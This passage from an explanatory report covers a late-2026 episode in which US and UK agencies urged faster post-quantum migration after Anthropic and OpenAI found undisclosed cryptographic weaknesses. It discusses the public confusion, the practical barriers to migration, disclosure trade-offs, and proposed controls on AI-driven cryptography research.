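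The agencies' advice doesn't fit a response to the lattice papers, because a weakness in ML-KEM would be a poor reason to adopt ML-KEM faster. Many readers nevertheless assumed that the agencies meant those papers, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the warning as a response to them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noticed that the NSA referred to more than one company and had left its guidance on the lattice standards unchanged.

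The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He said the discovery was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

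On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly, but they withheld their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the government took to warn anyone.

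| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | The new standards, in theory | Some older cryptography in use |
| Quantum computer needed? | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Told before the public | Several cryptographers and the US government | The US government, its British partner and some companies |
| Technical details | Published on 30 November | Withheld |

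The most detailed public guess came from Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his conclusion that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA might remain usable for a while longer. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a quantum computer able to run it.

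Valsorda based the guess partly on the algorithms that the NSA told operators to remove. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of those algorithms had been approved for national security systems anyway, and the NSA didn't say in its guidance that any of them was broken. Bruce Schneier gave the guess some support by writing that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Cryptographers may call a method broken when it takes less work to attack than its designers promised, even if the attack is still impractical. As of 7 December, no official had confirmed which algorithms were affected.

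### How the warning was received

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote on X that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal", and that people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He then backed away from this warning and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, called "not very clear". Elon Musk wrote that older protocols were no longer secure. The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell.

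Segal pointed out in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the agencies had not said this. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the move a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. That was a fair account of the public evidence, but it couldn't reassure anyone about findings the public hadn't seen.

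NIST, which sets the civilian standards, did not clear things up, because its statement came late on 3 December and named no algorithms. NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to move to those standards much faster, starting with critical systems. An operator could reasonably have read the statement as a response to the lattice papers alone.

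Anyone could check the lattice papers, and independent experts had prepared an explanation for the day of publication. The people who knew the details of the undisclosed findings were bound to secrecy, so everyone else who discussed them was guessing. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote that academic cryptographers had largely stayed silent, and that those who knew the details risked losing access to further information if they spoke publicly.

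### Why replacing encryption takes years

A hospital can patch its own computers without anyone else changing theirs, but both ends of an encrypted connection must support the same method. If the hospital moves to ML-KEM and an insurer's server supports only elliptic curves, the two can't connect securely unless the hospital keeps the old method available. It can switch that method off only after every insurer, laboratory and supplier has moved.

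Some equipment can't switch to post-quantum cryptography. Many devices check that an update is genuine with a public key stored in a chip, and if the manufacturer made that key permanent, the owner may have to replace the device. Post-quantum signatures are also much larger. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size hardly matters on a web server but can be a problem for a small sensor on a slow radio link.

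The NSA's advisory tells organisations to list every public-key algorithm they use, modernise the systems that issue certificates, decide what to do with equipment they can't patch, and move encrypted connections to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic. Compiling the list alone resembles the search for Log4j, because cryptography is hidden inside other companies' products.

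Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as do Signal and iMessage, so a small clinic that relies on cloud services will get some protection from its suppliers. Signatures are further behind. Nanos and colleagues reported that 40 percent of new website certificates use RSA, which is also the usual way to sign software. The SolarWinds intruders had to break into the company to get a genuine signature on their update. Attackers who could forge RSA signatures could sign a false update without breaking in.

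Even a completed migration can't protect messages that somebody recorded earlier. The NSA warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read once they could. A rule known as Mosca's inequality shows when this matters. Data is at risk if

$$\text{migration time} + \text{secrecy period} > \text{time until attackers can break the encryption}$$

Suppose a hospital needs 5 years to migrate, its patient records must stay secret for 20 years, and attackers will be able to break its present encryption in 8 years. A record sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 25, but an attacker who copied it in transit can read it from year 8. A login code that expires after a minute is safe as long as the migration finishes before year 8. Signatures also have more time, because a signature forged in year 8 can't affect a check that a computer made in year 5.

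Official timetables reflect this difference. President Trump signed an order in June that requires federal agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and signatures by 2031. Matishak and Martin give 2035 as the deadline for finishing everything, while Otto gives 2030. The later date matches the plan that Moody, Perlner and colleagues set out for NIST in October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). That plan includes the same 2030 and 2031 milestones, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

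That timetable lasted 37 days. On 3 December NIST said it would soon issue a faster one, Soghoian reported. The NCSC kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the most urgent work, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Both are rich software companies that know what the weakness is, and they still need up to seven months, so a power company with 20-year-old controllers will need much longer.

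### Should officials have waited?

The best reason to warn early was that replacing encryption takes a long time. An embargo like the one for Heartbleed wouldn't have worked, because nobody could secretly replace the encryption of every bank, hospital and government department. Officials could keep the details secret, but they had to tell a very large number of people to start work.

Buying decisions were also urgent. The NSA issued its warning 30 days before 1 January 2027, the date from which new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Any organisation that buys equipment with old cryptography in the meantime may have to keep using it for years. Segal thought many operators had delayed switching because the danger seemed abstract and the work expensive. A warning gives their security staff a reason to ask for money now. Listing the cryptography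 they use is worthwhile whichever algorithm turns out to be weak.

There is also a case for withholding the details, because an attacker who learned the method could start using it long before most operators had switched to new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. Even a vague warning helps competitors a little, because a mathematician who knows that a weakness exists will search harder for it.

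Soghoian argued against rushing the migration. He feared an upgrade as large as the Year 2000 repairs but without the years of planning and testing, and cited a recent outage at the US aviation authority to show how network changes can go wrong. Nanos and colleagues expected AI to write many of the changes faster than people could review them. A hurried migration could therefore interrupt the services it was meant to protect, even though the weakness might remain impractical to exploit for years.

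Missing details can also lead organisations to make the wrong change. Before the official warning, Nanos and colleagues expected that news of a break in RSA would make organisations rush to elliptic curves first. If Valsorda is right, they would have left a method that might still be adequate for one that probably wasn't.

The agencies were probably right to speak on 2 December, because waiting for full publication would have wasted time that operators need. But they could also have said that the findings had nothing to do with the lattice papers and left the new standards intact, as the companies told the public on 5 December. Saying so from the start would have revealed little to attackers and prevented much of the confusion.

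The NCSC's advice was easier to act on because it distinguished between organisations. Richard Horne, its chief executive, told those with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated dependencies to speed up their migration. He said most others should improve their general security and take "a measured approach" to migration. A regional hospital could still have trouble deciding which group it belonged to, since it holds sensitive records but has few staff to protect them.

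Soghoian wanted the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and to have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it also breaks codes. A panel like CIRG could have examined the undisclosed findings in confidence and published a short opinion on how urgent they were. The panel might also have leaked, and outsiders might have noticed it meeting, as they quickly did with the lattice workshop. But 21 named experts saying that operators had years, or only months, would have been more useful than rumours about which curve had failed.

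### Who may look for the next weakness

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI cryptography research, according to Soghoian. The agency had also proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings.

A first look at a discovery would give the government time to organise repairs before word spread. It would also give an agency that collects foreign intelligence early knowledge of weaknesses it might prefer to exploit rather than have repaired. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies are nevertheless adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

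CIRG urged AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, including which systems had resisted, what the companies had tried and how much effort they had spent. Standards bodies need those negative results to choose replacements, and a bank about to spend years installing a new method has good reason to want them too.
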